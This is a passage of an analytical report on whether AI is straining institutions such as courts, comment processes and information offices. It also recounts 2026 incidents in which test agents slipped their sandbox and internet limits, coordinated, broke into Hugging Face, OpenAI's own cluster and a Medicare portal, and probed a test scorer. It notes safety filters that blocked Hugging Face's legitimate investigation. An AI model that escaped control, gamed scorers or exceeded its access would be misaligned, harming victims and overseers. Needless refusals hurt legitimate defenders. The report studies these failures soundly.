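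Courts have yet to settle when a litigant's work with a chatbot is protected from the opposing side, and whether AI companies are liable for bad legal advice. On the same day in February 2026, a federal court in Michigan protected a woman's preparations with ChatGPT, while one in New York refused such protection to a defendant who had used Claude. In March the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had practised law without a licence and helped a user flood a court with frivolous filings. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case. If AI companies became liable, they might restrict what their chatbots will draft, and fewer filings would reach the courts.

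Changing how courts handle the cases would go further. Sherman reports in *Rising Pro Se Filings Push Federal Courts to Examine Case Management* that judges in the new Judicial AI Consortium want courts to adapt their case management rather than restrict access. Shah and Levy suggest sending more of the simple cases to magistrate judges, letting judges use AI more, or even creating a lower court that sorts the simplest cases mostly with AI. They read current guidance as forbidding judges from drafting opinions with AI, which would mean a court can use it for less of its work than a plaintiff can. A new court would require an act of Congress, but individual courts can change some of their procedures themselves.

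### Hammond's date for overwhelmed courts

The federal courts show only partial signs of strain, as defined here, and have not yet gone beyond it. They have more work, but there is no evidence up to mid-2025 that they do it more slowly or reach different results. They have kept their function and most of their rules. These figures also show no sign of the move to private arbitration that Hammond predicted, since cases with lawyers have not declined.

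Hammond's timeline has AI-assisted lawsuits overwhelming the courts between 2032 and 2035. The surge in filings began in fiscal 2024, about eight years before the start of that period, and it did not require AI agents. People used chatbots to draft and did the rest themselves. This supports Hammond's premise that the effort of suing was holding back demand, and suggests that he may have expected the increase too late. It also counts against any assumption that courts fail as soon as filings surge.

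Whether the federal courts will be overwhelmed by 2032 depends mainly on how fast filings without a lawyer keep growing. These rose by about 10,000 in fiscal 2025, or 32%. If they keep rising by 10,000 a year and other filings stay level, the courts will receive about 28% more civil cases in fiscal 2032 than in 2025. If they rise by 32% every year instead, the total number of civil cases will roughly double. Courts might absorb the smaller increase with better case management, but probably not the larger one under their present rules. Two years of rapid growth are too few to choose between these projections. Agents that can answer motions and track deadlines would also do work that chatbots still leave to the plaintiff.

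## Public comments, information requests and other open channels

Many public bodies have more control over what they receive than a federal court does, and a private organisation can stop accepting submissions altogether. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) looked for AI-linked surges in submissions in 12 countries. (This is Lewis Hammond of the Cooperative AI Foundation, not Samuel Hammond.) From an initial 2,288 services, it kept 84 cases in which officials or a reputable source had blamed AI for more demanding or more numerous submissions. In 87% of these, people used a chatbot to write the text and handled the rest of the process themselves. Submissions became longer or more complex in 90% of cases and more numerous in 60%.

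Schmitz and colleagues point out that a search for cases already blamed on AI can't establish how common such surges are, or whether AI caused them. They describe most of the strain so far as moderate.

### The FCC's 22 million comments

US agencies must usually publish a proposed rule and consider the public's comments before adopting it. Courts expect agencies to respond to any comment that raises a significant issue, but agencies do not have to count comments as votes. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) relied on that distinction in 2017, when it proposed to repeal the net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites.

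The proposal drew more than 22 million comments. An investigation by New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of them were fake (summarised in Arbel 2021, *New York Attorney General*). A broadband industry group spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million fake comments for repeal, at about 49 cents each. Against repeal, a 19-year-old in California submitted more than 7.7 million fake comments, and another 1.6 million came from a source investigators could not identify. None of this required modern AI. The industry group's contractors copied names and addresses from lists they already had, and one used data stolen in a breach.

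The FCC voted to repeal its net neutrality rules on 14 December 2017, seven months after proposing to do so. In a letter to senators (FCC, 2018), its chairman, Ajit Pai, wrote that the agency had never verified commenters' identities, did not decide policy by tallying comments, and had not relied on comments that merely stated a position. In the final order, the FCC refused any delay over "fake" names (Decker, *FCC says fake comments won't delay its net neutrality repeal*). In 2019 a federal appeals court declined to strike down the whole order (Justia's summary of *Mozilla Corp. v. FCC*, 2019).

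The agency kept functioning through the largest influx of comments on record without changing its rules. Everyone could still comment, but the number of genuine comments, roughly four million, gave them no extra weight. People whose names appeared on comments they had not written could only add a statement to the public record.

This would probably not work as well today. Schneier (2021) pointed out that investigators had detected the scheme because it was crude, and that AI could produce comments that seemed genuine. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) advises federal agencies on procedure. Its *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021) recommends software that groups identical or nearly identical comments, tests that a commenter is human, and labels for comments known to be computer-generated. A language model can word every comment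 differently, which makes grouping harder. It can also give each comment its own legal or technical argument. An agency can ignore bare statements of opinion, however many it receives, but it would have to read every plausible argument to find out which ones it must answer.

### A vote on gas heaters

The number of comments may have mattered more at the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board considered two rules that would have set sales targets for electric furnaces and water heaters and added fees to gas ones, starting at $100 for a furnace and $50 for a water heater. Agenda items normally draw a handful of comments, but opponents of the rules sent more than 20,000 emails through CiviClick, a company that advertises AI tools for writing to officials. The board rejected the rules 7 to 5.

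The evidence that the emails decided the vote comes mainly from people who are anonymous or have a stake in the claim. The Los Angeles Times investigation that exposed the campaign, *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026), cites agency insiders who thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the board. Matt Klink, the consultant who ran the campaign, said CiviClick had made "the ultimate difference", but Wilkins reports in *Barrage of Emails From AI Politics Platform Defeats Clean Air Initiative* that he said it in a sponsored interview.

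The board had reasons other than the emails to vote no. A federal prosecutor had threatened to sue, and by Klink's count almost 40 local governments opposed the rules. LAist's *As SoCal air regulators try to phase out polluting appliances* found that several of these governments had sent nearly identical letters drafted by a business federation's consultant, which is ordinary lobbying. Janet Nguyen, a board member who voted no, objected to the cost for households. Two changed votes would have reversed the result, so the emails could have decided it even if they weren't the main reason for the no votes.

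Nobody has established what AI did in the campaign or how many emails were fake. The district's cybersecurity staff contacted a small sample of the senders. Only five replied, and three of them knew nothing about the messages, according to Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. Even if those five were typical, the share of senders who knew nothing about the messages could be anything from about 15% to 95%. CiviClick says it contacted more than half a million people. If so, about 4% of them sent a message, and many of those senders may have been real opponents who clicked a button.

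The district took no action against the emails before the vote, and the public learned of the campaign's methods eight months after it. A spokeswoman said the agency had no clear rule for excluding AI-generated comments, according to ZDNet Korea's *AI로 정부 정책에 영향력 행사...美 대기질 규제안 부결*. Everyone could still take part in the process, but supporters and opponents who had written their own letters were competing for attention with 20,000 others.

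A similar dispute followed in the San Francisco Bay Area, where ten residents denied sending messages submitted in their names. The Los Angeles Times opinion article *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026) puts the number of comments there in the dozens and calls for a criminal investigation. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that regulators have since recommended delaying their rules on gas water heaters, though this does not show that the messages persuaded them.

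This danger differs from the overload described earlier. The South Coast board had no backlog and voted on time. If the emails misled the board, it acted on a false picture of public opinion, and extra capacity to process comments would not have helped unless somebody had also checked where they came from.

### Information requests and complaints

Requests for government records are closer to a true queue, because someone has to search for documents for each one. The US figures are the Justice Department's, as reported in the Brechner Freedom of Information Project's *FOIA requests, denials, backlogs, delays, costs surge in FY 2024* (2025).

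| | Fiscal 2023 | Fiscal 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests received | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |
| Backlogged requests | 200,843 | 267,056 |
| Average response time, simple requests | 39 days | 44 days |
| Requests granted in full | 16% | 12% |

The backlog grew by about 66,000 while annual requests grew by about 300,000, so agencies handled most of the increase. But people waited longer and fewer of them got everything they asked for.

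AI is only one of several possible causes of the growth in records requests. Massoglia (2026), in *People are requesting more government records than ever*, attributes it to public interest in accountability, to advocacy groups and companies, and to technology that makes requests easier to file. Some political campaigns use such technology. Columbia Journalism Review's *Too Many FOIA Requests, Too Little Transparency* (2026) describes automated systems, funded with right-wing money, that flood agencies with requests. It adds that requests nearly doubled in five years while the number of staff handling them stayed the same.

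The government itself made the problem worse in fiscal 2025. *The Freedom of Information Act Ombudsman 2026 Report for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), from OGIS, the office that oversees compliance with the law, found that 25 large departments and agencies had lost 16% of their full-time information staff and that their backlogs had risen by 27%. Losing 16% of the staff raises the work for each remaining person by 19% even if requests stay level, which is a reason not to attribute the whole backlog to AI. According to the National Archives (2026), agencies do report AI-generated requests and want better technology to keep up.

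In Britain, central government departments received 46,545 freedom of information (FOI) requests in 2025, up 21% from 38,536 the year before. In *Asking for more*, Rosenbaum thinks AI was probably one cause. *New guidance to support public authorities dealing with AI-generated FOI requests*, from the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, describes requests that are more numerous and complex, some of which misquote the law. The guidance was published in May 2026, about three and a half years after ChatGPT's release.

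The ICO's *Freedom of information (FOI) and artificial intelligence* changes no rules. It advises officials to ask for clarification, apply the existing cost limit to requests that are too large, and politely correct people who misunderstand the law. Officials must still help requesters. They can refuse vexatious requests, but Local Government Lawyer's *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications* notes that the test depends on a request's burden, motive and value, whatever tool produced it. Officials could not normally refuse a sincere request written by a chatbot as vexatious, even if ten thousand people each sent one.

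In British Columbia, AI tools have contributed to a surge in complaints to the information commissioner from people who want a refused information request reviewed. The provincial government introduced a bill in February to manage the volume of requests, and critics say it gives officials too much freedom to reject them, according to Ground News' *B.C. FOI complaints surge as AI tools drive more review requests*. Schmitz and colleagues report that Australia has considered bringing back application fees. The Netherlands responded more narrowly to a surge in objections to property valuations, by stopping middlemen from collecting fees on certain types of objection. This removed a commercial motive without charging homeowners.

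These are signs of strain and, in a few places, of reform. Requests have slowed agencies but have not disabled them in the way Samuel Hammond predicted.

### Two private channels

Clarkesworld, an American science fiction magazine, pays for stories and lets anyone submit one. Before ChatGPT, its editor, Neil Clarke, banned a small number of people each month, mostly for plagiarism. By 20 February 2023, he had counted about 500 machine-written stories that month and about 700 written by people. He closed submissions that day and reopened them about three weeks later.

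During those weeks, honest writers lost a place to sell their work. Clarke could have charged for each submission or demanded proof of identity, but he worried that such barriers would shut out new writers and those in poorer countries. He kept screening stories instead, which let these writers continue to submit but took up his own time.

The flood of reports at curl, a free program that other software uses to transfer data, came from people looking for rewards. From April 2019 the project paid for reports of security flaws. Chatbots made it easy to write a long, confident report about a flaw that did not exist, and a volunteer had to check each one by hand. According to Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, more than 15% of reports once described a real flaw, but fewer than 5% did in 2025. Volunteers therefore had to read at least three times as many reports to find each real flaw. LWN's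 *Stenberg* quotes him on the "serious mental toll".

Stenberg tried milder measures first. LWN describes a form that required people to declare any use of AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned offenders, who could open a new account the next day. Public shaming worked somewhat better, but not well enough. At the end of January 2026, about two years after he first complained publicly about AI-written reports, curl stopped paying rewards. The project also stopped helping researchers get paid by others, according to the notice quoted in Neowin's *Beloved tool, cURL is shutting down its bug bounty*.

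The curl project stopped paying for reports of flaws but still accepts them. The change hurts researchers who did careful work for the money, including some who used AI well. Tsai, in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, quotes a report that Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted submissions that had led to corrections. Few public bodies could copy curl's remedy. People who request government records want the records themselves, so an agency could remove that incentive only by refusing to do its job.

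### Software that reads the submissions

Governments respond by adopting AI more often than by adding obstacles. In the cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected, 25% of the affected bodies introduced AI tools, and 17% added fees, limits or other restrictions. Most of the tools handle a single step, such as sorting comments or detecting forged medical certificates.

Consult, a British tool, sorts responses to public consultations by theme. In 2025, the UK government compared its sorting with that of human reviewers on more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures. The tool's F1 score was about 0.76. F1 combines precision, the share of the tool's labels that were right, and recall, the share of the right labels that it found.

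F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

If the share of the tool's labels that were wrong equalled the share of correct labels it missed, each was about a quarter. People also disagree about themes, and the overall ranking of themes hardly changed, so the tool may be accurate enough to summarise what most people wrote. The government estimated that Consult could save officials 75,000 days of work a year across all its consultations, but this is a projection that the trial could not have measured.

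Sorting errors matter more where the law protects unusual comments. An American agency must answer even a single letter that identifies a serious defect in a rule, and a tool that sorts common themes reliably could still misclassify that letter. Former federal officials warn that courts may overturn rules made with AI, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). Having a person check every label would reduce the risk but lose much of the saving.

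### Agents on both sides

Samuel Hammond thought that government might become more efficient once agencies used AI themselves. This is plausible for public comments, because a machine can reduce 20,000 letters to a list of distinct arguments, and an official has to answer each argument only once. Efficiency is harder to achieve with information requests. Software can find the documents, but requests for different records need separate searches, and somebody has to take responsibility for what the agency withholds.

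Filters are a quicker defence, but they also catch honest people. Suppose an agency receives 20,000 manufactured comments and 1,000 genuine ones, and its filter removes 95% of the manufactured comments and 5% of the genuine ones. The agency loses 50 genuine comments, and more than half of those it keeps are still manufactured. Fees and identity checks also keep out honest people. Schmitz and colleagues expect governments to rely on such obstacles because they are quick to introduce, and warn that these measures mostly deter poorer people and those less comfortable with computers. In 2021, campaigners objected in Free Press' *Pro-Democracy Groups and Leaders Urge Federal Agencies Not to Silence Public* that even ACUS's draft advice might treat genuine mass comments as a disruption.

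When a letter took an hour to write, each one an agency received showed that somebody cared enough to write it. If an agent can write one in seconds, the number of comments depends mostly on who has the longest mailing list, and even a perfect reader could not tell from them how many people care. Legal scholars disagree about how much this matters. *Fraudulent Malattributed Comments in Agency Rulemaking* argues that the outrage over fake comments misunderstands the process, which was never a vote. The Center for Progressive Reform has published the opposite view, that agencies should take mass comments more seriously as evidence of what the public wants. The first view fits the FCC's legal duties better, but the South Coast board includes elected politicians, who can hardly ignore 20,000 apparent constituents.

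An agency could measure public opinion by surveying a random sample of people. A survey of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points, and nobody can flood it, because the agency chooses whom to ask. But under the Paperwork Reduction Act, US federal agencies generally need approval from the White House budget office before they put the same questions to ten or more people, and approval usually takes months.

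## The agent incidents of 2026 and how governments responded

In June and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of other organisations, including an American technology company and an Australian government agency. Nobody had told them to, and the direct damage was small. The incidents bear on Hammond's premise about speed, because companies and governments had to notice a new kind of harm, trace it and decide what to change. They do not test the two mechanisms in his argument, because the agents neither overloaded these organisations nor took over their functions.

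### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit security flaws, and had turned off some of their usual safeguards to do so. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone and without internet access. According to its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face's servers.

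Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face reported no sign of tampering with its public models in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

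| Date in 2026 | Event | Time from the start of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents going online and leaving messages for one another | about 6 weeks before |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage | 6 days before |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face | |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | 5 days |
| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring raises an alert | 8 days |
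| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack | 9 days |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | 10 days |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish their reports | 46 days |

OpenAI had chances to prevent the attack. The leaders who handled the outage in early July did not realise what the agents' messages meant, although another team had seen some of them in May. The leaders repaired the affected system and let the tests resume, and the agents were online again by 8 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

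Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, using a language model that sorts security alerts. It then used AI agents to go through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a task that would usually have taken days. It first tried commercial models for this, but their safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run on their own computers.

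But Hugging Face could not work out whose agents they were. When it publicly disclosed the attack on 16 July, it said that it did not know which model had powered it and that it had told law enforcement. Four days later, OpenAI realised that the agents were its own. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the company found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so. Meanwhile, the agents had also attacked OpenAI's own network, and on 19 July they gained full control of one of its research clusters.

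Both companies say that Hugging Face stopped the activity on its systems, but defences were only part of the reason the attack faded. Wijk and colleagues report that by the morning of 12 July many of the agents had reached the end of their scheduled runs, including all the main coordinators the investigators could identify, and that the attack had produced little of use to the agents that remained.

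### Inquiries into the attack

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate the agents' behaviour. Two METR staff members and Redwood's chief scientist worked at OpenAI for six days. The company did not pay them but gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. In its first statement on the attack, OpenAI (2026) had said that the agents were looking for the solutions to the test. After the investigation, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mostly looking for clues to how the test's automatic scorer worked, because many of them had impossible tasks.

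Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI limited the investigation to the events of 7 to 13 July. This excluded the break-in to OpenAI's own network and the company's handling of the affair. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though Wijk and colleagues say the report discloses any cut that was important to their conclusions. The public therefore has independent evidence of what the agents did that week, but only OpenAI's account of why nobody stopped them sooner. METR has since called for investigations in which outsiders could run the models, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

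US Senator Josh Hawley opened an official inquiry into the Hugging Face breach in early September, Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (September 2026). At the end of that month, an official at the Federal Trade Commission confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (September 2026) that this investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack. If that is right, the attack cannot have prompted the investigation.

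### The Medicare portal

The Australian case went much more slowly. Services Australia, which runs the national health insurance scheme, Medicare, had an old website where researchers could look up statistics. An OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine was blocked there and found a way around the block. It saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names that were not public. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

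Emails and text messages that the government released in November allow a detailed timeline. Most of the dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, and all are in Australian time.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
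| 11 September | Security staff at the agency read the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw, and the agency takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office hears of it | 92 |
| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, tells the public | 97 |
| 6 October | OpenAI appears before a parliamentary committee | 109 |
| 10 November | The government accepts all 18 recommendations of a review | 144 |

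(In the United States it was still 18 June when the agent got in. Counting from that date to 10 September gives the more familiar figure of 84 days, but it mixes two time zones.)

The public heard about the incident after 97 days. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find it in its records, then at least 29 more to tell anyone in Australia. The matter was then with the Australian government for 14 days before the public heard. OpenAI said it spent the 29 days "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It then emailed a public inbox for security tips. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the committee that staff had treated the matter as a technical one and looked for technical contacts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. He apologised and conceded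 that the agency might never have discovered the intrusion without the email (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*).

The agency was also slow to respond. Nobody read the email for almost 36 hours, a weekend passed before staff began to check the flaw, and the portal stayed online for more than five days after the warning. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, later said that the time between detecting a weakness and exploiting it had shrunk from about two and a half years to about ten hours. If he is right, a hostile agent could have used the same flaw many times while the agency was confirming it.

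Officials also had their own reasons to keep quiet. On 18 September the agency's head of information security wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about the breach without the government's consent. A briefing for the minister that day described the incident as "low impact", with no regulatory implications. Less than eight weeks later the government announced plans for an AI safety regulator with power to impose "significant penalties", as reported in Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The breach had not become any worse in that time, but Albanese had made public that a foreign company had broken into Medicare, a popular programme, and kept quiet about it.

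Australia has not yet imposed any new legal duties. According to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), the review only advised officials to consider deadlines for reporting incidents. The government intends to introduce legislation in 2027, and may need it because existing law has had no visible effect on OpenAI. The federal police told parliament that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a reposted news story.

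### Other incidents

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations since April during misconfigured tests, according to the Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). It disclosed a fourth incident in September. By October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. Not all were serious. Marles said agents had reached only public information on three other Australian websites. On one of them, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare's, the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data before it turned to the Medicare portal, according to Information Age.

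OpenAI found these cases by searching its own records. It was still searching in October, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the search goes back to November 2025. Anthropic told the Australian committee that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of an Australian government site. Nobody outside the company can check this, though it may well be true. The affected organisations can look only at their own logs, and Services Australia's staff had seen nothing unusual in theirs.

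### The companies' pauses

The companies that made the agents were the quickest to restrict them. After 20 July OpenAI locked away the model that had led the attack and delayed its largest training runs. On 18 August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had stopped external cybersecurity tests and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

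In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the whole industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* asked for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others, and OpenAI promised to match it. The evaluators are the most useful of these proposals because they could learn of a case like the Medicare breach without waiting for the company to report it. The slowdown had less support. Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, but implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, September 2026).

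On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got past restrictions on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. Within days the company had paused work again, this time stopping all other training and testing in which its most capable models used tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI also shelved a model planned for release in October because it did not reliably stay within its authority in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

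The companies gave something up by pausing, and they did so within weeks, faster than any regulator could have made them. But OpenAI decided when each of its pauses began and what it covered, and it can decide when the latest one ends. Between its August and September pauses, it began to release GPT-6 Astra, which it had placed in its highest category of cybersecurity risk. The new safeguards had not solved the problem by the incident of 20 September, little more than three weeks after the largest run went ahead.

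### The speed of public rules

Lawmakers had begun work on the main new laws before the attack on Hugging Face. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. On 2 August 2026, three weeks after the attack, it gained the power to enforce the act's rules on general-purpose AI models by demanding information from developers and fining them. But the act is poorly suited to this kind of incident, because it largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI never intended to release the model that led the attack. The exemption might not cover everything, since an older model that was already public also took part. That summer the EU also postponed the act's duties for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

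American states are a little behind. Illinois enacted a law on AI audits in July 2026, but the audits don't start until 2028. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, though a breach as limited as the one in Australia might not count as serious.

The federal government moved faster by using an accord instead of legislation. President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed it at the White House on 29 September, 80 days after the attack began. It commits the companies to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (September 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. If the companies keep to the accord,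 an auditor with full access might still find incidents that a company had missed or chosen not to disclose.

### Dependence on disclosure

One can read these events as a failure of oversight. Governments acted only after the harm, and mostly on what the companies chose to tell them. The Medicare case strongly supports this reading, since the victim, Services Australia, did not notice the incident and the company that knew about it said nothing for a month. Hugging Face did notice the attack on its systems, but it had security staff on call and its own AI tools, and it still could not identify the attacker. Most government offices are probably more like Services Australia than Hugging Face.

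The incidents did little damage, and no institution came close to collapse. They happened in training and testing, the companies and their victims contained them, and inquiries and pauses followed within weeks. Services Australia lost the use of an old statistics website but went on paying benefits. In this report's terms that is slight strain, while Australia's plans would amount to reform if parliament enacts them. These limited consequences are a poor guide to the next case, because the agents were trying to pass a test or answer a question, and they did little damage mainly because damage would not have helped them do so. Kwon himself warned the Australian committee that other people might use agents for such intrusions on purpose.

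The record on Hammond's premise about speed is mixed. Institutions can start an inquiry or halt a training run within weeks of learning about an incident, but binding rules take years. Even Australia, which reacted fastest, will not have its law before 2027. The premise also assumes that governments can at least see what agents are doing, which the Australian government could not do in June 2026.

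Faster reporting would solve only part of this problem. A legal deadline of 72 hours from when OpenAI recorded the Medicare incident would have cut the Australian government's wait only from 83 days to about 57, because the company did not know what its agent had done for the first 54 days. OpenAI has since begun to monitor its training runs as they happen, and it told the state government of New South Wales about a later breach within 48 hours.

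## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares the cases. Some technologies have more than one row because they affected several institutions. The lags don't all start from the same kind of event, so each entry states where the lag starts and ends.

| Technology | Institution | Mechanism | Lag | Outcome | Evidence that the technology was the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
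| Farming | Kin groups | Rulers could tax stored grain; farmers needed canals | About 3,400 years, from reliance on farming to the first states without a model to copy | Reform at first | Good on the order of events, disputed on the cause |
| Printing | Catholic Church | Pamphlets spread the case against it | 75 years, from Gutenberg's press to an officially Protestant Prussia | Replacement in some territories, reform in others | Moderate |
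| Printing | English monarchy | Pamphlets made compromise harder | 166 years, from the first press at Westminster to the civil war | Replacement for eleven years | Weak |
| Spinning machines | Parish poor relief | Lost earnings led to more claims | 65 years, from Arkwright's patent to the Poor Law of 1834 | Reform | Moderate on the hardship, weak on the law |
| Threshing machines | Parliamentary elections | Riots frightened voters | About 50 years, from the first machines to the Reform Act | Reform | Fairly strong on the riots, moderate on the Act |
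| Electric power | Town regulation of utilities | Networks outgrew the towns | 25 years, from Edison's first sales to state regulation | Replacement | Plausible but untested |
| Ride-hailing apps | New York's taxi commission | Passengers bypassed the taxi licence | 7 years, from Uber's arrival to the cap on vehicles | Reform | Fairly strong |
| AI coding tools | Code review at one company | Developers submitted more than reviewers could read | Under a year, from the order to double output to mostly automated review | Partial replacement | Fairly strong |
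| Chatbots | US federal courts | Suing took less effort | About 1 year, from ChatGPT's release to the surge in filings | Early signs of strain | Moderate |
| Chatbots | British information offices | Requests took less effort | About 3.5 years, from ChatGPT's release to official guidance | Strain | Weak to moderate |
| Chatbots | Clarkesworld magazine | Machine-written stories filled the queue | 82 days, from ChatGPT's release to the closing of submissions | Strain | Strong |
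| AI agents | Services Australia | An agent got into an old website | 144 days, from the break-in to the government's acceptance of a review | Slight strain, reform planned | Strong |

The evidence is better for smaller effects. An editor can count machine-written stories, and a company can use its logs to link an agent to a break-in, but historians still dispute what caused the first states and the English Civil War. Hammond's argument depends on large effects with a known cause. The Reformation comes closest, but even there the effect of a printing press may have been modest.

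### Three transitions as a reference class

In the conversation published by the Center for Humane Technology, Hammond said that if another technological transition is coming, we should by default expect institutional transitions "of similar magnitude". In Part III of the Foundation for American Innovation series, he called it his "null hypothesis" that widespread access to powerful AI will be at least as destabilising as the printing press. Statisticians normally use that term for the assumption of no effect, which they keep unless there is enough evidence against it. Hammond instead assumes upheaval, which puts the burden of proof on people who expect less of it.

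Predicting a new case from how often something happened in similar past cases is called reference-class reasoning. It works well for insurers, who have records of thousands of houses and know which ones burned down. Hammond has three cases. A rough way to turn such a short record into a probability is Laplace's rule of succession:

probability next time = (*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

where *n* is the number of past cases and *s* the number in which the event occurred. Three regime changes in three transitions give 4/5, or 80%. If we add the telephone and the electric light as two technologies that changed no regime, the figure drops to 4/7, or 57%. If we also count industrialisation as reform, because Britain kept its monarchy and Parliament, it is 3/7, or 43%. The rule assumes that the cases are a fair sample, which these are not, so none of these numbers is a real forecast. But they show how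 much depends on who draws up the list.

The telephone and the electric light spread during the decades in which the Russian, German, Austro-Hungarian and Ottoman empires fell. Both would belong on our list of cases if coinciding with regime changes were enough, but we leave them off because nobody thinks they brought down those empires. We therefore decide what caused what before we choose the cases, so the cases can't serve as independent evidence that technologies change regimes.

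Long lags make coincidence more likely. Suppose that a country has a political upheaval once a century on average, at random times. The chance of at least one upheaval in the *t* years after any given event is

1 − e^(−*t*/100)

That is 14% over 15 years, 49% over the 67 years from Gutenberg's press to Luther's theses, and 81% over the 166 years from the first press at Westminster to the civil war. Once a century is hardly too high a rate for England, where rebels or rivals had overthrown kings in 1327, 1399 and 1461, before the country had a press. Each time, however, another king took the throne. The abolition of the monarchy in 1649 was much rarer, so this calculation gives less reason to attribute it to coincidence.

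Hammond could reply that the telephone was never in the same class as farming. Carvalho (2025) makes a version of this argument in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, writing that there was "nothing normal" about earlier waves of automation and that industrialisation was a cataclysm that pushed advanced economies into building welfare states to ward off socialist revolution. This is a fair defence of treating the largest transitions separately, but it needs a definition of "largest" that doesn't depend on political effects, perhaps based on how many people's work changed. Farming and industrialisation would qualify, but printing, which employed few people, might not.

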